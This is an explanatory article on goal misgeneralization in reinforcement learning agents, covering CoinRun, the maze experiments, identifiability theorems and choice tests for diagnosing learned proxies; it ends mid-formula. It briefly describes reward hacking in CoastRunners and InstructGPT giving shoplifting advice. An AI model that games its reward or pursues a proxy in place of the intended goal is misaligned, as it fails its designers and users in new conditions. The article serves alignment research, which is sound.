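# Correcting Biased Proxy Goals in Reinforcement Learning Agents Without Data from the Test Distribution

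## What a learned proxy is and how an agent comes to pursue one

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Designers choose the reward to express a goal. But training covers only some of the situations the agent will meet later, and during training two different goals can produce nearly the same behaviour. If the agent learns to pursue the unintended goal, called a proxy, nothing looks wrong until conditions change and the two goals require different behaviour. Debiasing means any change to the training, the data, the reward or the network that aims to replace the proxy with the intended goal. Most of the evidence comes from small video games and mazes, and the standard example is a game called CoinRun.

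### CoinRun and the basic terms

Cobbe and colleagues introduced CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to measure how well agents perform on levels they have never seen. A level is one instance of the game, with its own layout of platforms and obstacles. A program generates each level from a number called the seed, so the supply of levels is practically unlimited. The character starts at the far left, and the only reward comes from a single coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character. The level ends when the character dies, when it reaches the coin, or after 1,000 time steps.

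The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes (here, the pixels on the screen) into an action. Its return is the total reward it collects in a level, usually with later rewards counting slightly less. Training adjusts the policy to increase the average return over the training distribution, which gives the probability of each level appearing in training. The test distribution, sometimes called the deployment distribution, gives the probability of each level appearing when the agent is in use.

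In the founding experiments on learned proxies, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels. The agents received a reward of 10 for reaching a coin, which was always at the right end of the level next to a wall. The researchers then changed only the coin's position, putting it in a random accessible place. The agents still dodged monsters and cleared obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) uses the same training and test conditions and illustrates the agent jumping over a coin in mid-level and continuing to the right.

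In this example, the intended goal was to get the coin and the proxy was to move right. The two coincided on every training level, so even a correct reward could not distinguish them. A distinguishing level is one where pursuing the proxy gives a clearly worse result under the intended goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) defines this precisely, treating each goal as a reward function. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. It is distinguishing by a margin C if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best return achievable under the intended goal. One such policy is enough, because an agent running right may still hit a displaced coin by accident.

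That happens often. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the standard agent collected the displaced coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. That figure means little without a baseline, because a crude script that picked at random among moving right, jumping right and moving down-right collected the coin in 55.50%. The trained agent ran past coins and jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it. Their correction method, ACE, reached 71.70%. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) did the same check by hiding the coin from view, and the agent's average reward over ten training runs hardly changed. Langosco and colleagues did find that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than a coin-blind baseline, so the coin may have had some slight influence.

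Goal misgeneralization is the name for all this: competent pursuit of a proxy outside the training distribution, after training on a correct reward.

### Two failures that resemble it

An agent can also do badly in new conditions because its skills stop working. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues produce this capability failure in CoinRun by changing the contrast of the agent's image. Shah and colleagues show both capability failure and pursuit of the wrong goal in one agent, which had to visit coloured spheres in a 3D world in an order it did not know at the outset. In training, a partner bot often knew the order, so following it earned reward. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they instead swapped the partner for one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it and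 kept incurring penalties, even though it could observe its past rewards. It did much worse than an agent acting at random, while the stuck agent was merely useless. Researchers therefore worry more about agents that skilfully pursue the wrong goal than about agents that lose their skills.

Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test to distinguish goal misgeneralization from capability failure. The test calculates how probable the agent's path would be if the policy were seeking some goal, averaging over many possible goals. It compares this with how probable the path would be under an arbitrary fixed rule linking observations to actions, averaging over many such rules. If the goal-seeking account fits better and the test reward is low, the policy has misgeneralized its goal. They tried the test on paths they had constructed in a 20-by-20 grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that the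 policy was goal-directed for paths that headed competently to the old goal location, and 0.0674 for paths imitating a capability failure. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so in practice people judge by looking at behaviour.

Shah and colleagues add the condition that the system must also be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would bring out the ability. This definition is more useful for correcting an agent because it picks out the cases where the agent already has the skill and only its goal needs to change.

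The distinction is less clear than these definitions suggest. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes agents that thoroughly beat the computer opponent at the video game Pong but cannot return the ball once the opponent's paddle is hidden. In the ordinary game, the vertical positions of that paddle and the ball have a correlation of 99.6%, which nobody introduced deliberately, so an agent can track the ball almost as well by following the paddle. The failure looks like incompetence, but it seems to have the same cause as the one in CoinRun, a spurious feature that predicted the right action in training without being what made it right.

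Reward hacking is a different problem, in which the reward itself is wrong. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts the case of CoastRunners, a racing game in which Amodei and colleagues rewarded an agent with the in-game score, assuming it would reflect finishing the race. The agent scored 20% more on average than human players but failed at the race. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two problems by how the agent scores on the reward it trained on: a reward-hacking agent scores highly, while an agent pursuing a misgeneralized goal scores poorly once conditions change. A better reward function would not have helped the CoinRun agent.

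With language models it can be hard to tell whether the model learned a proxy or the feedback rewarded the bad behaviour. Shah and colleagues discuss but do not settle the case of InstructGPT, which OpenAI tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but which gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Its training may have contained few harmful questions, so that "give an informative answer" was a proxy that had always worked. But the raters were also told to put helpfulness first, so their feedback may have favoured this kind of answer.

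### Other proxies, and more than one in the same agent

The CoinRun result might be specific to that game, and Langosco and colleagues built other environments to show that proxies take other forms. In one, the agent was a mouse in a maze whose cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and it kept going to that corner after they moved the cheese. They then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner, and enlarged the region step by step. The agents did better as the region grew, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, well after location had stopped being a perfect guide to the cheese.

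A second maze removed position as a factor. The agent trained on reaching a yellow diagonal line, then faced a yellow gem and a red diagonal line at test time. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the line to get there. This agent favoured colour over shape, whereas *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that shape usually outweighed colour in its own mazes. Choosing the gem is a mistake only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines, and no amount of training on yellow lines could establish that.

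In the third design, the proxy is a means to the intended goal. The agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only opening a chest earns reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and gathering them was nearly always right. At test time the proportions were reversed, and the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory display.

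Langosco and colleagues also looked inside the CoinRun agent and found that it had learned more than one proxy. Their training method uses an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates how much return to expect from the current state and so guides the actor's learning. The two share most of one network. On 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view, the critic's estimate rose sharply at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic's proxy was apparently tied to the end wall. To test whether the actor shared this proxy, the researchers made the wall permeable. An actor aiming for the wall should have stopped there or turned back, but this one kept moving right and passed through all 114 times it reached the wall, although the critic's estimate typically peaked just before the wall. The actor had learned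 "move right", while the critic had learned something closer to "be at the wall". Inferring the agent's goal from its critic would therefore have identified the wrong proxy, and repairing the critic alone might not change the actor's behaviour.

In all these environments, researchers built in the correlation and then broke it. This shows that the failure can happen but gives little evidence of how often it happens without such design. Shah and colleagues make this caveat about many of their own examples, though they found the sphere-visiting agent above rather than designing it.

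### Why the training return barely registers the difference

Suppose that a share α of the training levels have a displaced coin. One agent seeks coins and always gets them. Another simply runs right: it gets every coin in the ordinary levels and, to borrow the rate that Armstrong and colleagues measured, about 59% of the displaced ones. Suppose too that neither ever dies, and ignore discounting. With 10 points per coin, the average returns differ by

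10 × α × (1 − 0.59) = 4.1α.

| Share of levels with a displaced coin | Coin-seeker's average return | Right-runner's average return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9.996 | 0.004 |
| 2% | 10 | 9.918 | 0.082 |
| 100% (test) | 10 | 5.9 | 4.1 |

With no displaced coins, the gap in average return between the right-runner and a perfect coin-seeker is zero, and longer training cannot change that. With coins displaced in 2% of levels, the gap is 0.082 points. An agent that sought coins but died in one level out of a hundred would lose 0.1 points, so the right-runner would have the higher average return, and anyone watching the training curve would have no reason to suspect that it was pursuing the wrong goal.

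Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove the general version. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so it loses at most α on average. Real training never reaches the exact optimum and stops within a tolerance ε of it. If α is no larger than ε, a policy that pursues the proxy, and will continue to do so in the test distribution, is within that tolerance.

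The theorem shows only that training may return such a policy. Whether it does depends on what kinds of solution the network and the training algorithm favour, which researchers call inductive bias. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy relies on simpler features or gives more frequent feedback. "Go right" is simpler because the agent doesn't have to recognise coins, and keys give more frequent feedback than chests.

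They trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in varying shares of levels. Perhaps their most encouraging finding is that the failure largely disappeared at just 2%, and more randomization helped further. In the calculation, 2% barely changes the average reward, but a plausible explanation is that learning does not depend on the average alone. An agent that runs right loses the full 10 points in a level where it misses the coin, and ordinary levels don't counteract this because both goals earn the same there. Given enough episodes, even a very small difference in average reward can therefore steer training. Other environments may need more randomization. Abdel Sadek and colleagues needed about 10% in two of their own maze environments, and much rarer levels need separate treatment.

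### When the test distribution is out of reach

The 2% remedy relies on training levels whose coins are placed as in the test environment. Langosco and colleagues note that this experiment was the exception to their rule of never showing the agent test conditions during training. A designer who can sample from the test distribution, and knows the correct reward there, can train on it. The problem is harder when the designer cannot do this, because the conditions of use lie in the future or are too dangerous or expensive to rehearse, or because nobody knows which of the many things that stayed fixed in training will change. Shah and colleagues say the core difficulty is anticipating all the relevant kinds of variety.

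Brown and Young point out that frontier AI systems are trained in several successive stages, some of which are explicitly meant to shape the system's values. Using mazes as a deliberately simple stand-in for this process, they trained 108 agents to seek either one object or two objects in succession. They then offered the agents pairs of objects in combinations that training had never rewarded or penalized. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. In about 90% of held-out pairs, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one the agent would pick more often. Agents trained in two stages were still drawn to features of their first goal after the second stage, even when the second goal did not share those features. A proxy can therefore come from an earlier stage of training that the person correcting it did not run.

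In the CoinRun replication by Shah and colleagues, an agent trained with coins scattered over only the rightmost 20% of each level went on to collect coins placed anywhere. This suggests that designers can sometimes prevent an agent from learning a proxy. The agent had never seen a coin near the start or in the middle of a level, so the training data did not need to resemble the test data closely. The data did need to break the link between the coin and the end of the level, and whoever chose the data had to know, or guess, that this was the link to break. What can a designer do with the training levels, a reward that is correct on them, and no examples from the test distribution?

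## What information a correction needs when the test distribution is withheld

When two goals earn the same reward in training, a correction has to supply information about which one the designer meant. The available methods differ mainly in the source of that information.

### Why the training levels cannot decide

The maze agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line. Suppose one designer wants it to reach yellow objects, another wants it to reach lines, and each writes a reward function. The two functions give the same reward at every step of the training levels, because the only object to reach is both yellow and a line.

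If both designers run the same training algorithm with the same random seed, they get the same policy. The untrained agents are identical, so they take the same actions and collect the same observations and rewards. The algorithm then adjusts both policies in the same way, so the agents keep behaving identically until training ends. The code of the two reward functions differs, but training uses only the rewards that the code outputs.

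A debiasing method that uses only this training experience is another algorithm with the same input. It might penalise complicated policies, use a different network, give extra weight to levels where the agent did badly, or hold back some training levels for validation. Any of these could change the agent's goal, but the change would be the same for both designers, so it could help one and hurt the other.

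A short calculation gives the size of the loss. Put the agent in a test maze with a yellow gem and a red line, where touching either object ends the level and the kind of object the designer wanted is worth 1. Regret is the best return achievable in a level minus the return the agent actually gets, and the best achievable here is 1 (ignoring discounting). Let p be the probability that the agent ends up at the gem. If the designer wanted yellow objects, the agent's regret is 1 − p. If the designer wanted lines, the agent reaches the line with probability at most 1 − p, so its regret is at least p. The worse of the two cases is therefore at least

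max(1 − p, p) ≥ 1/2.

An agent that always goes to the gem has a regret of 0 for one designer and 1 for the other. An agent that picks an object at random guarantees a regret of exactly 1/2, but it is not a corrected agent. Adding more training levels of the same kind does not change the bound, because the calculation does not depend on the number of levels.

Outside information lowers the agent's average regret. If nine in ten designers who train agents on yellow lines wanted lines, an agent that always went to the line would have an average regret of 0.1. A single level with both objects and a reward signal would lower regret further, since touching the gem earns 1 under one reward function and 0 under the other.

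The calculation assumes that the goals agree exactly in training. If they differ slightly, the data do hold some evidence. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, calculate how much for supervised learning, where a model trains on inputs paired with correct answers, called labels. Suppose one of two curves generated n noisy data points and someone has to say which curve it was. Let ε be the typical (root-mean-square) gap between the curves over the training range, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. Whatever method the person uses, for at least one of the curves it gives the right answer with probability no higher than

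Φ(√n · ε / 2σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the noise is 100 times the gap, this limit is 52% with 100 data points, 69% with 10,000 and 94% with 100,000. Cross-validation, which scores a model on training data held back from it, faces the same limit.

Simulated games often give rewards without noise, so a single level where two goals earn different rewards could in principle show which goal is correct, but training may still fail to produce an agent that pursues it. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network on noiseless data from the sine curve between −π and π. A certain polynomial stays within about 1.1% of the curve in that range but diverges rapidly from it further out. The network's error was 0.3% inside the range and about 156% between π and 3π. An identical network that received sin x and cos x as inputs, instead of x, had an error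 of 0.3% in both ranges. The person who chose those inputs already knew that the curve repeats, and the training error did not indicate how much this choice would matter.

Aguilar and colleagues also show that data from just beyond the training range can distinguish the candidates if they diverge quickly enough there. This may partly explain why Shah and colleagues needed to scatter coins over only the last fifth of each CoinRun level.

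### Pooled data and the ZIN theorem

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, proved a matching result for data that someone has collected under several sets of conditions and then pooled. Their example uses images of the handwritten digits 0 and 1, coloured red or green. A model has to predict a label that shape and colour both predict imperfectly. One of these features is invariant, meaning that its relation to the label stays the same in all conditions, while the relation between the spurious feature and the label changes. With two equal groups of images, the data could have arisen in either of these ways:

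| Which feature is invariant | Group | Shape matches label | Colour matches label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | A | 75% | 80% |
| Shape | B | 75% | 90% |
| Shape | A and B pooled | 75% | 85% |
| Colour | A | 80% | 85% |
| Colour | B | 70% | 85% |
| Colour | A and B pooled | 75% | 85% |

The pooled data are identical in both cases. For instance, shape and colour both match the label in 63.75% of images, and neither does in 3.75%. Someone can see which feature holds steady by comparing the separate groups, but not from any number of pooled images. The theorem shows more generally that whenever pooled data contain spurious features, a different division into invariant and spurious features could have produced the same data.

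Lin and colleagues built both versions and tested models on images where the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time. Ordinary training scored 14.5% when shape was invariant and 80.1% when colour was. EIIL, a method that guesses the groups from the mistakes of an ordinarily trained model, showed the opposite pattern, scoring 67.2% and 17.8%. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) trains a model to use features on which one predictor is the best for every group at once. Given the true groups, it scored 66.4% and 84.7%.

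A test on the shape version alone would have made EIIL look successful. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (Creager, 2023), by one of EIIL's inventors, reports the same weakness. There, EIIL matched or beat IRM when colour predicted the training labels better than shape did, and failed when colour was the weaker predictor. EIIL works if the ordinary model has learned to rely on the spurious feature. A debiasing method for agents relies on the same assumption if it treats whatever the agent learned first as the proxy.

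Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, reached a similar impossibility result for graphs, such as diagrams of molecules, and proposed two assumptions to avoid it. Every spurious feature's relation to the label must differ between at least two groups, and the invariant and spurious features must not be equally informative about the label in any group. The second assumption doesn't seem to resolve the counterexample from Lin and colleagues by itself, although Chen and colleagues say it does. In the table above, shape and colour differ in strength in every group under both explanations, yet the pooled data are identical. Their method also uses an assistant model that must pick up the spurious part, so it seems to depend on much the same assumption as EIIL.

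The remedy in *ZIN* is to record extra information about each example, such as when or where it was collected, and use it to recover useful groups. Lin and colleagues prove that their method requires this information to meet two conditions. Given the invariant features, it must add nothing about the label. For each spurious feature, it must also allow some grouping in which that feature's relation to the label changes. The designer can't compute this information from the labels, or from the inputs and labels together, because it would then violate the first condition.

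In a test on satellite data, a model trained on other continents had to classify land cover in Africa. Recording the location raised accuracy from 58.3% to 66.1%. Climate records, which carry extra information about land cover, raised it only to 62.5%. EIIL reached 64.8% with no record, so a correct assumption about the bias can work nearly as well as recording the location. For an agent, the equivalent record might be the version of the level generator, or the site where a robot made each run.

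### How much the training conditions have to differ

Knowing the groups helps only if they differ in the right way. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) work out what this means in a simplified linear model with Gaussian noise. Each input is a list of d numbers. The label is a linear function of a k-dimensional invariant part of the input, plus noise. The other d − k dimensions are spurious. In each group, they equal the label multiplied by that group's coefficients, plus noise. The task is to recover the invariant part.

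No amount of data identifies the invariant part if the coefficients are the same in every group. The theorem requires the differences between groups to cover every spurious direction, because a direction along which the coefficients never vary cannot be distinguished from the invariant part. With d dimensions, k of them invariant, this takes at least d − k + 1 groups (17 when d = 20 and k = 4), though fewer can be enough when the spurious variation has a simpler structure.

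Zhou and colleagues measure diversity by γ, which in the simplest case is the largest difference between groups in the average value of any spurious feature. If the variation is also strong enough in every direction, the number of examples needed from each group is proportional to

k(d − k) / (mγ²),

where m is the number of groups. Halving the diversity quadruples the data requirement. In their synthetic tests, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of invariant features that the method picked out from 20% to 100%. Their tests on photographs are less clear. There, the "high diversity" condition also had a weaker spurious correlation, so ordinary training improved as well, and diversity alone can't account for the gain.

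Zhou and colleagues' main theorem concerns computing time. They construct problems with as few as two groups in which the data identify the invariant part. An exhaustive search through the candidates would find it from a manageable number of examples, but no algorithm could find it in a reasonable (polynomial) time. The proof assumes that a particular problem, finding a few relevant features hidden among many, has no fast solution. Well-known conjectures motivate this assumption, but Zhou and colleagues don't claim that it follows from them. They also stress that the theorem describes the worst case and that many practical problems have structure that makes recovery easier. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that correcting a typical agent is intractable. It does imply that one method's failure doesn't show that the data lacked the necessary information.

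These theorems are about prediction, not action, and their numbers do not apply to agents. The lesson about diversity probably does. The CoinRun training levels varied in layout but not in the coin's position.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from the behaviour of someone already pursuing it, has similar results. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) show that an observer can't identify the reward by watching behaviour in one fixed environment, but can recover as much of it as theory allows by choosing how actions change the environment. This takes only a logarithmic number of experiments. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which watching several experts, who share a reward but act in environments that work differently,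 identifies the reward up to an additive constant. Acting well in a new environment requires less than this, so a correction might not need to identify the intended goal completely.

### What a favourable bias can provide

The agent may still learn the intended goal if its inductive biases happen to favour that goal. Langosco and colleagues think goal misgeneralization depends mostly on such biases.

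Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, make a good case for relying on inductive bias in some situations. They imagine a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. A rule that swaps the two answers whenever this pixel is yellow would also fit the data, yet nobody expects a trained network to learn it. They attribute this to sparsity, a preference for rules that depend on few features.

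Their theorem assumes that the true rule and the learned rule each use at most k of the n available features, and that the learned rule fits every training example. With enough examples, the learned rule is then also accurate under any test distribution that matches the training distribution on the features either rule uses, even if all the other features change arbitrarily. The number of examples needed grows with k log n, so adding many irrelevant features increases it only slightly.

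The match has to include the features the learned rule uses, which limits how useful the theorem is for correcting proxies. In CoinRun, "get the coin" depends on the coin's position. Moving the coin changes the distribution of that feature, so the theorem gives no guarantee about an agent that learned to run right. A preference for sparse rules doesn't help either, because "move right" is the sparser rule.

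Bias can also vary from one training run to the next. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the yellow-line maze. In one test, 100 agents that differed only in their random seed chose between a green line and a yellow gem. Many preferred the line, others preferred the gem, and most remained competent at reaching their choice. Colour probably explains the preference for the green line. Screens make yellow by mixing red and green, and some agents had apparently learned to detect the yellow line through the green channel. Someone who had trained only one of these agents might have concluded that it sought lines. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

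A developer can still use a bias that seems to favour the intended goal, but the evidence that it does so has to come from outside the training levels. With this much variation, the evidence also has to be about the particular agent that will be deployed.

### Choosing a method by the information available

"Without test data" can mean several things, and a practitioner should establish which one applies before choosing a method. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume the most favourable case, in which the designer can generate new levels and the reward function stays correct on them. Their minimax-regret training searches for levels where the agent's regret is highest, so nobody has to know the proxy or which levels would expose it. They caution that the reward function may be wrong in these unusual cases, and that the approach may need replacing if every level available before deployment is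 non-distinguishing.

When the designer can generate a situation but has no formula for the correct reward in it, a person or a language model can judge the agent's behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) uses a language model. In the gem-and-line calculation, if the judge names the wrong goal with probability e, whichever goal the designer meant, an agent that competently follows the judge has an expected regret of e. A judge who is right 90% of the time therefore reduces the worst-case expected regret from 0.5 to 0.1.

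A designer's prior knowledge can substitute for new levels. Creager describes methods that alter the textures, lighting or camera positions in an agent's training data because the designer knows these don't affect the physical state. A designer who can name a misleading concept may also be able to remove it from the network's internal representation.

Unlabelled observations from the test conditions relax the restriction on test data, and Lin and colleagues treat them as a separate setting. Screenshots with coins in the middle of levels would show that the coin is not always at the end wall. They would not show which of the two the agent should reach, because the screenshots are the same whichever goal the designer meant. The bound of 1/2 therefore still holds for an algorithm that receives only these screenshots and the training experience. The screenshots are mainly useful for helping the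 designer decide which levels to build or what to ask a judge.

| What the designer has | What it can settle | Methods to consider | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training levels and their rewards only | Nothing between goals that agree on those levels | Changes to the network or training algorithm that favour the likelier goal | The bias favours the proxy, or varies with the random seed |
| Training levels with a record of the conditions behind each | Which cues keep a stable relation to reward | IRM with known groups; *ZIN* with a suitable record | A proxy that never varied looks stable |
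| New levels with a correct reward | Any choice between goals that these levels separate | Adding distinguishing levels; minimax-regret training | The reward is wrong in unusual levels, or the generator can't produce the ones that matter |
| New situations that someone else judges | The same choices, as far as the judge is right | Feedback from people or language models | The agent learns the judge's mistakes |
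| Knowledge of concepts or causes | Which cues the agent should ignore | Varying irrelevant features; removing a named concept | The knowledge is wrong, or the agent needs the cue it loses |
| Unlabelled test observations | Which training correlations break | Using them to design levels or questions for a judge | They leave open which goal the designer meant |

Designers can combine these sources, and the easiest adequate one depends on the system. In CoinRun, the designer controls both the level generator and the reward code, so moving some of the coins is simpler and more reliable than altering the network. A team that has only recordings of a robot can't generate new environments as easily, and may have to rely on its records of where each run took place and its knowledge of the task. Several of these methods also require some idea of which cue the agent is following. A designer has to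 name a concept before removing it, and a judge needs to see situations where the competing goals lead to different behaviour.

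## Finding out which proxy the agent has learned

To find out which cue an agent follows, a designer can put the agent in situations where following different candidate cues would lead to different actions, and record which action it takes. The designer has to be able to build these situations, but they do not have to resemble the test distribution.

### Listing the candidates and testing them

The first step is to list the features that coincided with reward in training. The list should include the intended goal, the colour, shape and position of whatever the agent reaches, events that usually come just before the reward, and any correlations that the agent's own habits create. Language models can suggest candidates. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, GPT-4 suggested that a maze agent might have learned to go to a fixed location.

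Several goals can closely fit the same behaviour. An informal forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, gives examples from a grid game in which an agent scores points for collecting apples while five monsters chase it. The agent can also collect shields, which destroy monsters on contact. It may have learned to collect both shields and apples, to collect shields only while monsters exist, or to collect exactly five shields and then apples. All three goals might work about equally well in short episodes full of monsters. In longer episodes, the agent kept collecting shields after the last monster had gone, which fits only the first goal. The post suggests that training tends to produce the simplest goal that works, but it reports no experiment testing this.

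The designer then builds two kinds of test. A counterfactual pair is two inputs that differ in only one feature, and it measures how much that feature drives behaviour. Shah and colleagues created such a pair by hiding the coin in CoinRun. A two-object choice tests which of two features the agent follows by offering it objects with different features, such as the yellow gem and the red line. The designer runs each test in many levels, swaps the objects' places so that position does not decide the outcome, and records which object, if either, the agent reaches first.

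Raw choice rates need a baseline, because an agent can run into one object on its way to the other. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured how often this happens by making the second object invisible. Agents still stepped on it about 20% of the time, so the researchers treated an 80% choice rate as a full preference. They measured competence separately, by how many steps the agent took to reach either object. A trained agent needed 4 steps on average and a random one 96. An agent that splits its choices evenly and takes 4 steps is competent and indifferent between the two features, but one that takes 96 has probably lost its skills.

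The network stays fixed during these tests, and the designer can record the agent's choices without knowing which are right. Training on the same situations would be an attempt to correct the agent, and would require a correct reward in them. It would also change the agent, so the earlier choice rates would no longer describe it. The designer would then need new situations to test the result, because the agent might have learned only the cases it was trained on.

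The procedure finds only proxies that someone thought to list. Ramanauskas and Şimşek put some of their agents in mazes where both objects were invisible, and a few still reached one of the objects in about 38 steps on average, far sooner than a random agent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek don't know what these agents were following, and ranking colour against shape would not have revealed it.

### A worked example

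The numbers in this example are invented. An agent in a simulated warehouse earns reward for putting parcels in a bin. In every training level the bin is blue, square and next to the door. The designer wants the agent to use square bins, whatever their colour or location, and lists colour, shape and location as the features it may have learned to follow. For each pair of these features, the designer builds 200 levels with two bins. One bin has the first feature, the other has the second, and neither has the third.

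| First bin | Second bin | Used first bin | Used second bin | Used neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, round, far from door | Red, square, far from door | 150 | 40 | 10 |
| Red, round, by the door | Blue, round, far from door | 108 | 84 | 8 |
| Red, round, by the door | Red, square, far from door | 160 | 30 | 10 |

In levels where the agent used one of the two bins, it chose colour over shape 79% of the time, location over shape 84% of the time and location over colour 56% of the time. If it also ran into an invisible second bin in 15% of levels, a full preference would appear as 85%, so the 84% would mean that the agent almost always prefers the bin by the door to the square one. With 192 choices, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so the 56% doesn't establish a preference for location over colour, and the designer would need to run more levels to tell whether there is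 one.

The designer can rank the features by giving each one a score, where the difference between two scores is the log odds that the agent chooses one feature over the other. With shape's score set to 0, colour scores ln(150/40) = 1.32 and location scores ln(160/30) = 1.67. These scores predict that the agent will choose location over colour 59% of the time, close to the observed 56%. A large mismatch would have meant that no single ranking described the agent.

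A counterfactual pair alone could have missed the colour proxy. If the designer had painted the training bin red and left it by the door, the agent might have used it as often as before, because it could still find the bin by location. The choice tests show that moving the bins around in training may not be enough, because an agent that can no longer rely on location could fall back on colour, which it prefers over shape.

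The ranking can also change from level to level. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a maze agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained with cheese always in the top-right region. In about 5,000 mazes with a junction where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three distances (from the corner to the cheese, and from the junction to the cheese both in a straight line and along the path) predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. The straight-line distance mattered even after accounting for path length, which suggests that cheese attracts this agent more when it is closer on the screen. An average choice rate would hide this, so a designer should vary distances and layouts within each test and check whether the agent's choices depend on them.

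### Brown and Young's 298 maze agents

Brown and Young ran the most systematic version of these choice tests. Their agents saw an 8-by-8 maze as an image and had to reach an object in it. They earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for each step that did not reach it. The training objects were black, red or blue, and shaped like a cross, a plus, a diamond or a ring. One agent trained on each of the 12 combinations for 3 million steps. Eight copies of each agent then trained for another 3 million steps, each on a different one of the eight red or black objects, which gave 96 two-stage agents. Another 190 agents trained with a distractor in the maze, a second object that did not affect the reward.

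For testing, Brown and Young added the colour green and two shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. This made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with each pair. Using the Elo system from chess, they fitted scores like those in the warehouse example to three quarters of an agent's pairs, then used the scores to predict the results for the rest. Leaving out near-ties, the predictions were 89.73% accurate, averaged over the agents trained with and without distractors. A designer with a similar agent may therefore need to test only a sample of the pairs.

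On average, shape influenced the single-stage agents' choices more than colour did, but this depended on the particular shape and colour. The agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the agent trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Black had the least influence of any feature, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

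Early goals persist. For example, the agent that trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses remained strongly drawn to blue objects and to diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new feature. An agent trained on red diamonds and then red crosses valued red more and crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses. Reversing the order of two such goals could change the final preferences considerably.

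Knowing which proxy the agent has learned matters when correcting it with further training. If the agent follows red, training it on red crosses may strengthen the proxy and leave the agent with little tendency to seek crosses, so the new training objects should not be red.

### Predicting choices from the training history

Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's choices from a description of its training. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's 4.8 million network weights with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them:

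1. Describe each object by a list φ of ten zeros and ones, one for each colour and shape. A red cross has a one for "red", a one for "cross" and zeros elsewhere.
2. Give the object the value v = φ · Sw. Here w is the list of ten numbers that stands in for the agent, and S is a table that sets how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects the value of another.
3. Turn values into choices. With objects a and b in the maze, the predicted probability of reaching a first is exp(v_a) / (1 + exp(v_a) + exp(v_b)). The 1 represents reaching neither.
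4. Simulate a training stage by adjusting w in 100 small steps, each in the direction that most increases

   J = p + τ h(p),

   where p is the predicted probability of reaching the training object and h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). The second term is largest when p is one half, so it stops the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable, and τ sets its strength. A second training stage starts from the w that the first one produced.
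5. Compare the predicted choices with those of real agents, and adjust S, τ and the starting value of w to reduce the difference. These come to 57 numbers, and all the agents share them.

Without a distractor, the simulated training stops when the training object's value v_g reaches 1/τ, and the new w is

w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − v_g) / ‖Sᵀφ_g‖²] Sᵀφ_g,

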